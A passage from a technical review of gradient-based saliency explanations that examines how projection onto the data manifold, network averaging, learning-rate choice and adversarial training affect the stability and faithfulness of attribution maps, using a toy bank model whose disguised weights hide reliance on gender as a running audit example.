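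Ghorbani and colleagues argue that, in their own attacks, the saliency map correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original and the perturbed input, and that the two maps differ because the network's behaviour does. Neither they nor Dombrowski and colleagues split the changes into tangent and normal parts, so their experiments can't show how much of the instability concerns directions that occur in the data.

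An explanation can also be stable but useless. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) observes that minimising sensitivity alone leads to a constant explanation, such as a map that highlights the centre of every picture. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) found a milder version of this problem with SmoothGrad on MNIST. As the smoothing radius grew from 0.1 to 2.0, the maps became steadily more stable. Their infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the effect of changing the input, fell at first and then rose. Some smoothing improved both stability and fidelity, but the most stable maps were not the most faithful.

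Ye (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, reports a similar trade-off for a different kind of stability. Stronger smoothing made maps depend less on the random details of training, but took them further from the plain gradient. Smoothing can't remove every artefact, because if the gradient is $(1, 0, 3)$ at every noisy input, the average is also $(1, 0, 3)$.

One difficulty is deciding which inputs should have similar explanations. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests measure the weakness of the network rather than of the attribution method. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies of an image when the random noise was up to 0.05, and 85% at 0.06. They propose comparing only inputs that are close together and have similar logits for the predicted class. This is sensible, but two inputs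 can have similar logits for different reasons. For example, the points $(1.01, 1)$ and $(1, 1.01)$ have identical outputs, but their maps should differ.

Different measures of stability can also disagree about the same network. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* found that adversarial training made maps steadier under input noise, but less steady relative to the change in the logits. On CIFAR-10, the logit-relative measure rose from 2.33 to 2.55, where lower is better. Part of this rise may come from dividing by the change in the logits, which adversarial training tends to reduce.

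### Training with larger steps

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) try to lower curvature by training with a much larger learning rate, the number that sets the size of each training step. They leave the explanation, the architecture and the training loss unchanged.

The argument starts from the stability of training. Suppose the loss near a minimum is $\tfrac{1}{2} a \theta^2$, where $\theta$ is a parameter and $a$ is the curvature. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $\theta$ to $(1 - \eta a)\,\theta$, which shrinks only if $a < 2/\eta$. In a sharper minimum, each step overshoots and lands farther from the minimum than it started. With $\eta = 0.005$, training can settle where the curvature is below 400, but with $\eta = 0.5$ the limit is 4. Training close to this limit is known as the edge of stability.

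This limits curvature with respect to the parameters, whereas a saliency map depends on the inputs. To connect the two, the researchers use an earlier inequality between the logits' sensitivity to the inputs and to the parameters:

$$c(x)\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x z\|_2^2 \ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta z\|_2^2$$

The factor $c(x)$ depends on the sizes of the weights and of the signals in each layer. If it doesn't fall as the learning rate rises, larger steps should on average lead to lower input curvature. The paper tests this assumption only on a three-layer MNIST network. The result also assumes that training has nearly converged, and it doesn't cover adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each parameter.

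Another weakness in the proof makes it less convincing than the measurements. The inequality limits the size of the input gradient, but not how quickly its direction changes as the input changes. To draw a conclusion about direction, the proof drops the second derivatives of the logits and keeps only the curvature that the softmax adds. With two classes, that curvature can change the length of the map but not its direction, while with more classes it can also change the direction by shifting weight from one rival class to another.

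For each of 500 images, Mehrpanah and colleagues searched for the small perturbation that most changed the direction of the map. A score of 0 means the direction did not change, and a score of 2 means it reversed completely. The table gives the results for ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. ViT-B/16 is a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

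| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |

For ResNet50, the improvement means the worst-case turn fell from about 36 degrees to about 6. The penalty worked equally well but made training about four times slower.

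The comparison probably overstates the method's benefit. The researchers deliberately kept the small learning rate below the edge of stability so that the alternatives would train reliably. For ResNet50, the small rate was 0.005 and the large rate was 0.5. Engineers often train such networks at a rate of around 0.1, so many existing models may already have part of the benefit.

Results on smaller datasets were mixed. On CIFAR-10, the sensitivity of a ResNet18's plain gradient fell from 0.35 to 0.24, but the sensitivity of its Integrated Gradients rose from 0.11 to 0.14. On STL10, which has little labelled data, a small transformer's plain gradient hardly improved and its Integrated Gradients got worse. The method also generally failed to stabilise maps made from a transformer's attention weights, which show how much each patch draws on the others. The researchers trained every network from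 scratch and left full ImageNet and pretrained models for future work.

When an input feature never varies in the data, its first-layer weights keep their starting values, because their training step is zero at any learning rate. A network trained with a larger learning rate could therefore produce much steadier maps that still highlight these features.

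## Correcting the explanation by projection, averaging and retraining

Several researchers try to remove the normal component from the explanation without changing the model. The corrected map can better show how the model treats real inputs, but the model stays as easy to attack as before.

### Projecting the gradient onto the data

Anders and colleagues replace the gradient with its tangent component. If $q_1, \dots, q_d$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the tangent directions at $x$, the corrected map is

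$$\hat h(x) = P\,\nabla f(x), \qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i\, q_i^{\top}$$

Models with the same outputs on the data manifold have the same gradient component tangent to it, so a manipulator who changes only the normal component can't change the projected explanation.

The imaginary bank shows how this works. With taxes fixed at 0.4 times income, the only normal direction is $n = (0, 0.4, -1)$, and projection subtracts the part of the weights $w$ that lies along it:

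$$Pw = w - \frac{w \cdot n}{n \cdot n}\, n$$

For the original weights, $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$, the fraction is $0.04 / 1.16 \approx 0.034$. For the disguised weights, $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$, it is about 1000.034. Both sets of weights project to about $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$, so gender again makes up 88% of the total.

For a linear model, retraining can give the same result as projection. Suppose an auditor trains a new linear model from zero weights to reproduce the bank's scores. Each training step adds a combination of real applicants' features, so the weights never gain a normal component. Once the scores match, the new weights equal the projected ones.

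For input times gradient, Anders and colleagues multiply the projected gradient by the input. A man with an income of 0.5 who pays 0.2 in tax gets attributions of 0.9, 0.043 and 0.007, which still add up to his score of 0.95. Integrated Gradients is harder to correct because its path can leave the manifold, and points off the manifold have no tangent directions to project onto. Anders and colleagues use the projection at the input for the whole path, which they found more robust in practice.

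The projected map gives taxes a score of 0.034, although the original model ignores taxes. This is unavoidable because projection can't distinguish that model from others with the same outputs. The split between income and taxes also depends on the units. If the bank rescaled taxes so that the highest was 1, every applicant's tax figure would equal their income figure, and the projected map would be $(0.9, 0.05, 0.05)$. The tax share of the man's financial attributions would rise from 14% to 50%, with no change to the applicants or the decisions.

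### Estimating the tangent directions

For real images, nobody knows $P$ exactly. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues estimated it by fitting a 30-dimensional flat surface to each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. They chose 30 by checking how well that many directions could reconstruct the images.

The method works only if the neighbours are small variations of the image. On CIFAR-10 they were not, so the team trained an autoencoder for each class and used its decoder, $\psi(z)$. The decoder's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every number in the code. A singular value decomposition splits it into three factors:

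$$\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial z} = U\, \Sigma\, V$$

The columns of $U$ with the largest singular values are the directions in which the image changes fastest as the code changes, and they serve as $q_1, \dots, q_d$. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs. Anders and colleagues proved that the method is exact for an ideal autoencoder, which reconstructs every image perfectly and produces only images on the manifold. They have no proof for real autoencoders, and they expected that applying the method to ImageNet would be difficult and require a lot of computation.

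They also tested an adversary who knows about the projection. They retrained a FashionMNIST network to make its projected maps, instead of its plain ones, look like the number 42. The projected maps resembled the target much less than manipulated plain maps did, even when they more than doubled the weight on matching the target. With exact tangent directions and unchanged outputs, this attack could not work, so any success must come from errors in the estimated directions or from small changes in the outputs.

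A small error in the estimated directions can matter a lot when the normal component is large. Suppose the bank's auditor has to estimate the tax rate. The table shows the disguised model's projected map for three estimates.

| Estimated tax rate | Gender | Income | Taxes | Gender's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.400 (correct) | 0.90 | 0.086 | 0.034 | 88% |
| 0.401 | 0.90 | −0.78 | −0.31 | 45% |
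| 0.410 | 0.90 | −8.5 | −3.5 | 7% |

The projected map of the original model hardly changes across the three rows, so an estimate that looks adequate on an unmanipulated model can still fail on a manipulated one.

The bank is an extreme case, but ordinary networks have the same problem. Shamir and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, 3.2% of an attack's squared length lay along the manifold. If the gradient splits in the same way, its normal component is 5.5 times as long as its tangent component. A projection that left a tenth of the normal component would then have an error more than half as long as the tangent component.

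Projecting onto too few directions removes variation that real images have, while projecting onto too many keeps some of the normal directions. Estimates of MNIST's dimension range from 7 to more than 150, so reconstructing the images well with 30 directions doesn't show that 30 is the right number.

### How closely attributions follow a known manifold

A dataset with an exactly known manifold avoids these estimation errors. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) built one with a variational autoencoder, which is trained so that random codes decode into plausible images. They trained it on MNIST with codes of ten numbers, then decoded new random codes into digits of 32 by 32 pixels. A separate network labelled the digits, and the team discarded many whose labels were ambiguous. The remaining images lie on a 10-dimensional surface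 in a 1,024-dimensional space, and the decoder's Jacobian gives the tangent directions at each image.

Short codes could not produce realistic images for CIFAR-10 and two medical datasets, so the team passed real images through an autoencoder, used the reconstructions as the dataset and estimated the tangent directions from the decoder.

They measured the alignment of an attribution $A$ with the manifold as the fraction of its length that survives projection:

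$$\frac{\|PA\|_2}{\|A\|_2}$$

A random vector scores about $\sqrt{d/D}$, which is 0.10 for the generated digits. The table gives the average scores; those for CIFAR-10 come from the images in a user study.

| Dataset | Random vector | Gradient | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated MNIST digits | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 reconstructions | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

These are fractions of length, so they look larger than the shares of squared length from Shamir and colleagues' results. About 10% of the gradient's squared length lies along the manifold for the digits and 7% for CIFAR-10. Even for input times gradient, more than 80% of the squared length lies outside the manifold.

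Bordt and colleagues give results for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients only as graphs. They report that both methods, like input times gradient, were better aligned than the plain gradient on all six datasets, but also that SmoothGrad brought no improvement on the generated digits. Input times gradient did best on those digits and on CIFAR-10, while SmoothGrad did best on handwritten letters and both medical datasets. When they enlarged the digits to 256 by 256 pixels, which adds dimensions but no variation, every method became less aligned.

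The random baseline for chest X-rays looks wrong. The paper gives a score of 0.20, but its stated code size of 7,168 numbers and image size of 57,344 pixels imply 0.35. The graph for that dataset covers scores from only 0.15 to 0.40, so unless the stated code size is the mistake, many of the X-ray attributions may be no better aligned than random vectors.

On the generated digits, the gradient was no better aligned with the manifold than a random vector at the start of training. It became much better aligned in the first steps, then less aligned as the network fitted the labels more closely. Frozen starting weights can't explain the later decline, because they don't grow. The network's output may become flatter along the manifold within each class, or training may itself add gradient components normal to the manifold. These explanations can't be distinguished by the alignment score alone,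 because it depends only on the ratio of the gradient's tangential and normal components.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee alignment either. Bordt and colleagues proved this with data on a closed curve that runs parallel to the $x_1$ axis for half its length and perpendicular to it for the other half. The label is the sign of $x_1$. A maximum-margin network classifies every point correctly, but its gradient always points along $x_1$, so it is tangent to the curve at about half the points and perpendicular at the rest.

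Projection would leave a blank map wherever the gradient is perpendicular to the curve, even though $x_1$ alone determines the label. The same happens with the margin $x_1$ on a circle, because at $(1, 0)$ the gradient points straight out of the circle and its projection is zero. The blank map correctly shows that a small step along the circle would barely change the output, but it would mislead anyone asking why this point differs from one on the opposite side.

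### Whether a better-aligned map is a better explanation

Bordt and colleagues propose that attributions are more structured and explanatory the better they align with the manifold. To test this, they asked 30 students to compare pairs of images, without telling them that the images were explanations. On the generated digits, the students judged the tangent part of an attribution more structured than the normal part in 580 of 600 comparisons, and never judged the normal part more structured. On CIFAR-10, they judged that input times gradient highlighted the object better than the plain gradient did in 217 of 300 comparisons, and the reverse in 36.

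The students judged how the maps looked, but a map can look good without describing the model. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random vector from the tangent directions is perfectly aligned and has visible structure, but is unrelated to the classifier. They therefore treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. In a shorter version of the paper published in 2023, they narrowed the main claim from explanations to "perceptually-aligned" attributions, meaning ones with visual structure that people can interpret.

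In another test that illustrates the same problem, Bordt and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy fell. On the generated digits, ranking pixels by how closely they aligned with the tangent directions lowered accuracy more than any attribution method did, even though this ranking ignores the classifier. A method scores well on this test if it finds pixels that carry information about the label, whether or not the original network used them. They note that the ranking would fail if images also contained irrelevant objects that vary.

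### Averaging over networks and over noise

Averaging the gradients of several retrained networks can weaken the normal component without an estimate of the manifold. If $n$ networks have the same tangent component and unrelated normal components of equal length, averaging leaves the tangent component unchanged and shrinks the normal one by a factor of $\sqrt n$. If the tangent component makes up 3.2% of the squared length of a single network's gradient, it would make up 25% for the average over 10 networks and 77% for the average over 100.

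Black and colleagues found that combining networks roughly doubled the agreement between attributions on their main measures. But averaging can't remove a normal component that the networks share, such as the sensitivity of convolutional networks to a constant grey border. The average gradient is also the gradient of a different model, one that averages the networks' outputs. If only one of the networks makes the decisions, the average may not describe it well.

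SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Ye found that this made the maps of two networks more similar, even when the networks were trained on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. The similarity might come from what the two sets have in common, or averaging might have removed detail that distinguished the networks.

Anders and colleagues expect projection to make maps less noisy, because the components it removes are essentially random. But Mehrpanah and colleagues, in their paper on the explanation gap, argue that a grainy map can accurately reflect a network that relies on fine detail, in which case a smoother map would hide that reliance. These accounts are compatible, since a network can respond strongly to fine detail even if the training data never required it to.

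They define the gap as the squared difference between the gradient of the original model and that of the smoother model that an explanation implicitly describes. Because they usually can't compute the smoother model's gradient, they compare the average spatial frequency of the two maps, which measures how grainy they are. For a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, SmoothGrad lowered this frequency from 0.390 to 0.286 (in units of $10^{-4}$), while Integrated Gradients left it almost unchanged at 0.396. SmoothGrad made little difference for two networks pretrained on ImageNet, lowering the frequency from 0.263 to 0.247 for ResNet50 and from 0.222 to 0.221 for a transformer.

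This substitute for the gap can miss large errors, because two maps can be equally grainy and highlight different objects. The gap itself measures faithfulness only to the full gradient. The projected map is the one that reveals the discrimination in the bank's disguised model, but projection would look extremely unfaithful by this measure, because it removes a vector of length 1,077 and keeps one of length 0.9.

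### Choosing words on which networks agree

Explanations for text are harder to correct by projection, because a small step in the direction of a gradient rarely turns one word into another. Melamed and Caruana instead choose words by comparing the classifier with other networks trained on the same data from different starting weights.

Their film-review classifier receives 500 words, each represented by 64 numbers. The gradient therefore splits into 500 vectors, one per word. The method has three steps:

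1. Discard every word whose gradient is longer than a chosen threshold.
2. For each remaining word, compute the cosine similarity between the classifier's gradient and that of each other network, ignore the sign, and take the average.
3. Return the ten words with the highest averages.

The first step relies on the theory that normal components tend to be unusually long. Melamed and Caruana set the threshold at 0.1, on a scale normalised for convenience, after seeing a gap there in the distribution of gradient lengths. The second step relies on their earlier result that what remains of the starting weights after training points in unrelated directions in different networks.

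In one example, a negative review of a Steven Seagal film, the words with the longest gradients were neutral. Two common attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, also highlighted mostly neutral words, while the new method highlighted words from phrases such as "a poor story line" and "an impossible plot".

Their other example is a malicious script for PowerShell, a language that network administrators use. The gradients were largest for routine network settings at the start of the script. The new method highlighted the commands that download hidden content, decode it and run it.

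These choices look sensible, but the only evidence is one review and one script. Melamed and Caruana did not measure how often the method picks the right words, or test whether removing those words changes the prediction. A person reading the review would also pick the negative phrases, so the result may reflect what the review means rather than how the classifier reached its answer.

The method has other weaknesses. A word that matters greatly to every network could have a long gradient, and the first step would discard it. Because the second step ignores signs, two networks count as agreeing even if the same change makes one's prediction more positive and the other's more negative. Similarity is also less informative for one word than for a whole review, since two unrelated vectors of 64 numbers have an average absolute similarity of about 0.10. The comparison also makes sense only if all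 the networks represent words by the same 64 numbers.

### Explaining the data or auditing the model

A related dispute concerns Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. They divide a prediction among its features by averaging the change in output each feature causes when it is revealed, over every possible order of revealing them. The method must fill in the features not yet revealed. It can draw them independently of the revealed ones, which may create impossible combinations, or draw values that are plausible given the revealed ones, which keeps the input close to the data.

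Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for drawing replacement values for removed features independently of the features that are kept. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues for values that are plausible given the kept features, because independent draws generally break the constraints that real data satisfy.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They tested both versions on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and each applicant could change up to ten top-ranked features to their average values. Changing the features ranked highest using independent draws lowered the predicted risk far more, because the other version gives credit to correlated features that the model may not use.

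In the second task, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. Using plausible values identified more of these genes, because it spread credit among correlated genes instead of favouring the few that the model happened to use. Chen and colleagues conclude that most explanations should be true to the model, but that a biologist looking for causes should prefer ones that are true to the data.

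Deliberate manipulation complicates the loan example. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models that rely only on a sensitive feature, such as race, for real inputs but behave differently on impossible ones. Shapley values that use impossible inputs can then give the sensitive feature no credit. Sarpong and Commey recommend restricting such methods to inputs on the data manifold, which would prevent the models' behavior on impossible inputs from masking their reliance on the sensitive feature.

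An attacker is not restricted to the directions that projection keeps. The projected map makes the bank's disguised model look as hard to attack as the original, but a tiny misstatement of taxes can still overturn a decision. Projection removes the direction that this attack uses, and by Shamir and colleagues' estimates it would also remove most of a typical attack on an image classifier.

Melamed and Caruana acknowledge that a correct explanation doesn't protect a malware detector from adversarial examples. They argue that filtering an explanation is easier than defending a model, because no attacker is trying to defeat the filter. That argument holds for an analyst who wants to know what a script does, but malware authors do try to defeat the detector, and they could look for harmless edits among the routine settings with long gradients, which the method discards.

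A security audit should therefore start from the full gradient of the margin and follow it with a many-step attack. This requires no estimate of the manifold, so errors in the tangent directions can't make the audit miss a weakness. But an audit for discrimination depends on knowing which changes occur among real applicants, and an error of 0.01 in the tax rate is enough to hide the evidence.

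## Changing the model so that its gradients follow the data

Unlike projection, which changes only the explanation, adversarial training changes the model. It can shrink the model's gradients in directions in which the data never vary, which would improve the explanation and also block the easiest attacks.

To first order, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ raises the training loss $\ell$ by $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of its gradient. Training on attacked inputs therefore roughly means minimising

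$$\ell(x) + \varepsilon \, \|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_*$$

The first term depends only on the model's outputs on the data, while the second depends on its slope in every direction. Flattening the model in a direction normal to the data therefore lowers the second term without changing the first.

The model with weights $(1, 0, 3)$ and $x_3 = 0$ in all the data shows the effect. Suppose its output should equal $x_1$, which has variance 1, and training minimises the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the squared length of the gradient:

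$$(w_1 - 1)^2 + \lambda \, (w_1^2 + w_3^2)$$

Without the penalty, $w_3$ stays at its initial value. The penalty shrinks $w_3$ towards zero, because no other term in the loss affects it, and makes $w_1$ settle at $1/(1+\lambda)$. The table shows the weights after gradient descent has run for 100 units of time, where one unit is the time an error in $w_1$ takes to shrink by a factor of $e$ when $\lambda = 0$.

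| Penalty $\lambda$ | $w_1$ | $w_3$ | Squared gradient length along the data | Output at $(2, 0, 0)$ | ℓ2 distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 10% | 2 | 0.63 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 2.71 | 12% | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.0001 | 100% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0 | 100% | 0.18 | 2 |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the map no longer highlights $x_3$, and an attacker gains nothing by leaving the plane. With $\lambda = 10$, the penalty also removes slope needed to fit the data. This penalty is the same as weight decay in a linear model, but in a deep network it acts directly on the gradient, whichever weights produce it.

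Robustness also limits how far someone can disguise a model. Suppose the imaginary bank's model gives a male applicant a score of 0.95, and no change to the input smaller than 0.5 may overturn it. The model's weight vector can then have a length of at most $0.95/0.5 = 1.9$. With this limit, the bank can lower gender's share of the total absolute gradient only to about 29%, compared with less than 0.1% without it.

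*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) claims that a robust classifier's gradients resist arbitrary manipulation because its training loss includes an attack that depends on them. This is true for the gradient of the margin but not for the gradient of a single logit, because adding the same function to every logit can change that gradient without affecting any attack.

### Noise in all directions and noise along the surface

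Adding random noise to the training inputs also penalises the gradient. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and the model already fits the data, the expected squared error is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big(f(x + \epsilon) - y\big)^2 \approx \big(f(x) - y\big)^2 + \sigma^2 \|g\|_2^2$$

*Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) studies the effect of first projecting the noise onto the tangent directions. The penalty then becomes $\sigma^2 \|g_T\|_2^2$, which does not penalize the normal component of the gradient.

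One study added noise to training inputs to improve a model's predictions. In a high-dimensional space, Gaussian noise is almost perpendicular to the data manifold, so it mostly produces inputs that would never occur, which the researchers consider uninformative. They trained small networks to predict a function on six curved surfaces in three dimensions. On the Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet, Gaussian noise left the error unchanged, noise tangent to the sheet lowered it by 38%, and noise that followed the sheet's curve lowered it by about 54%. On the other five surfaces, the differences were mostly within the margin of error.

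For explanations and attacks, ordinary noise is better than tangential noise because the unrealistic inputs it produces constrain the normal component of the gradient. Tangential noise would shrink the weight of 1 in the model above and leave the weight of 3 in place, making the map more misleading. But ordinary noise has a limit on surfaces like the Swiss roll, which fold back close to themselves. A step perpendicular to such a surface can land near another part of the data, with a different correct answer.

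### The first observations of clearer maps

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the loss gradients of networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible features for adversarially trained ones. Large perturbations also made the adversarially trained networks' inputs look like images of another class. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that people ignore small perturbations, so a network trained to ignore them should process images more as people do. They called these experiments exploratory, and the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that such claims still rested mostly on visual inspection.

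Etmann and colleagues put a number on the resemblance between an image and its saliency map. They defined the alignment as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot g|}{\|g\|_2}$$

For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, this alignment equals the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, so a more robust classifier must have better-aligned maps. In the model above, both rise from 0.63 to 2.

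They then trained networks with penalties of different strengths on the loss gradient. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both MNIST and ImageNet, although it eventually levelled off on MNIST. For individual images, alignment and robustness were closely correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet, where the networks were much less linear. A robust ImageNet network therefore tends to have maps that resemble their images, but a clear map for one photograph doesn't mean that the network's prediction for that photograph is hard to change.

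Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. Black pixels have the value zero and add nothing to $x \cdot g$, even when the missing ink identifies a digit. Alignment with the image also differs from alignment with the data manifold. If the data lie on a circle around zero, the vector $x$ points out of the circle, so a perfectly aligned map would be perpendicular to the circle.

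### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the clearer maps by the manifold. They add Gaussian noise $u$ to an input, take its normal part $u_N$, and compare how much each changes the output:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x + u_N) - f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x + u) - f(x)\big)^2}$$

A model with a small $\rho$ is off-manifold robust. Their first theorem states that for very small noise, $\rho$ equals $\|g_N\|_2^2 / \|g\|_2^2$, the share of the gradient's squared length that is normal to the manifold. This follows because small noise changes the output by $g \cdot u$, whose expected square is $\sigma^2\|g\|_2^2$, and the noise's normal part changes the output by $g_N \cdot u$, whose expected square is $\sigma^2\|g_N\|_2^2$. For weights $(1, 0, 3)$, $\rho$ is 0.9.

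The theorem shows that making a model more robust off the manifold, relative to its overall sensitivity, is the same as turning its gradient towards the manifold. It doesn't show that any training method does this. Srinivas and colleagues argue for that separately, with reasoning similar to the example with $\lambda$. A penalty on the whole gradient splits into a tangent and a normal part, and only the tangent part conflicts with fitting the data. They admit that they have no rigorous proof for neural networks.

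They also argue that the best possible classifier has gradients along the manifold. This Bayes-optimal classifier knows the true probability density $p(x \mid j)$ of images in each class $j$. If the classes are equally common, its gradient is

$$\nabla \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x) \, \nabla \log p(x \mid j)$$

Each gradient on the right is a score, the direction in which an image becomes more typical of a class. Real data have no density off the manifold, so Srinivas and colleagues first add noise to spread the data out. They assume the scores lie along the manifold, so any combination of them does too. A background unrelated to the class contributes equally to every score and cancels out. The gradient should then highlight only the object. They call the surface that remains the signal manifold.

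The argument has two gaps. First, if each class lies on its own surface, the difference between two scores can point from one surface to the other. This happens in the suppressor example, where the classes lie on two parallel lines and the best classifier's gradient is perpendicular to both. Second, the cancellation requires the background to be independent of both the class and the object's appearance. Wilming and colleagues' suppressor shares noise with the informative feature, so the best classifier's gradient highlights the suppressor too.

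Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, a smoothness penalty, noisy inputs or ℓ2 adversarial training, using ten random seeds. They used an autoencoder with a 128-number code to estimate the directions tangent to the data manifold. They then added random noise of a fixed length, either along the estimated manifold or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the output changed.

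Networks with little or no robustness training responded more to noise perpendicular to the data manifold than to noise along it. As the training became stronger, their response to perpendicular noise fell steadily while their response to noise along the manifold stayed roughly constant, until they responded more to noise along the manifold. One would expect this if flattening the model in perpendicular directions does not hurt its performance.

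The reversal could occur even with about 95% of the gradient's squared length still normal to the manifold. For small noise of equal length, the two responses are equal when the tangent share of the gradient's squared length is 128/3,072, or 4.2%, the same as for a random vector. Any larger share produces the reversal. The result for ordinary networks fits Shamir and colleagues' estimate of 3.2% for attacks on CIFAR-10, which also used 128 tangent directions.

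### Three regimes of robustness

With even stronger training, the response to noise along the manifold also began to fall, and accuracy dropped steeply. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes. Weakly robust models are accurate but respond strongly to noise perpendicular to the manifold. Bayes-aligned models are accurate and respond less to perpendicular noise than to noise along the manifold. Excessively robust models are also insensitive to differences between real images, so they classify those images badly. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that nobody should train a model to be more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier, and they criticise benchmarks that reward robustness equally in all directions.

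The clearest maps came from the middle regime. Srinivas and colleagues measured clarity by comparing each gradient with a score estimated by a diffusion model, using a visual similarity metric that matches human judgements well. The similarity rose with robustness, then declined. They found the same pattern on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

These comparisons used the gradients of logits. For the main CIFAR-10 results, Srinivas and colleagues summed the logit gradients of all ten classes. That sum, like a single logit, can change without affecting any prediction. Using only the predicted class's logit gave similar results. The measurements are therefore better evidence that robust networks encode what images look like than that their gradient maps show how they reach their predictions.

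Another test avoids this problem by measuring outputs. Srinivas and colleagues placed a handwritten digit and the letter A one above the other in random order, with only the digit determining the class. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks have their largest gradients at informative pixels.

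### Why ℓ∞ attacks favour sparse maps

Many models can fit the same data, and the norm that limits the attacks affects which one training favours. For example, length is always twice girth in the fish data, so any weights $(a, b)$ with $2a + b = 3$ give every fish the same margin. The table compares three such models for the fish at $(2, 1)$.

| Weights | Property | ℓ2 attack needed | ℓ∞ attack needed |
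|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, -1)$ | Original model | 1.34 | 1 |
| $(1.2, 0.6)$ | Smallest ℓ2 norm | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| $(1.5, 0)$ | Smallest ℓ1 norm | 2 | 2 |

The model that best resists ℓ2 attacks has exactly the tangent component as its gradient, while the one that best resists ℓ∞ attacks has a sparser gradient that is partly normal to the data manifold. A sparse map from ℓ∞ training therefore doesn't have to follow the manifold.

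Lunk and colleagues proved a general result about this preference. They let the number of training examples and hidden neurons grow while the attack size and the strength of weight decay shrink to zero together. In the limit, training selects, from the classifiers with the lowest possible loss, one that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_* + \alpha \, [f]$$

Here $[f]$ measures how large a network's weights must be to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack size. For ℓ∞ attacks, the first term is the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient.

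The theorem covers two-class problems and networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that training finds the best weights or comes very close, and that the data have a positive density everywhere in the input region. The second assumption rules out data on a thin manifold, which leaves most of the region empty. The theorem's training objective matches standard adversarial training only for certain losses.

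Under the last assumption, that there is data everywhere, the expected cross-entropy loss has at most one minimiser, so there are no alternatives to choose between. With the absolute error, which the theorem also allows, there can be several minimisers, but they differ only where both classes are equally likely. In the fish example, the model is instead free to vary in directions without data. A similar preference for small gradients seems plausible there, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

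Experiments with deeper networks support the broader idea. On CIFAR-10, training against even small ℓ∞ attacks made maps sparser, with little loss of accuracy. Weight decay alone did not increase sparsity on a measure that ignores the gradient's overall size.

### Whether a clearer map is more faithful

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines adversarial training with feature-map smoothing. After the network's first block, a Gaussian filter blurs each channel, a learned layer mixes the blurred channels, and the network adds the result back to the unblurred signal. The smoothing is meant to suppress rapid variations that make the gradient unstable. On FashionMNIST, adversarial training had made the gradient less stable relative to the logits, and smoothing reversed about two-thirds of that loss. On CIFAR-10, smoothing made almost no difference.

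Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps on a scale of 1 to 5 for ten images from each of these two datasets. The maps came from an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and one with added smoothing, and the students did not know which was which.

| Network | Enough information to understand the decision | Trust in the classification | Chosen as easiest to understand |
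|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarially trained with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students clearly preferred the maps from robust networks, though even the best ratings were close to the middle of the scale. Their trust did not match the networks' accuracy, since the two robust networks made about twice as many errors on ordinary test images as the network the students trusted least.

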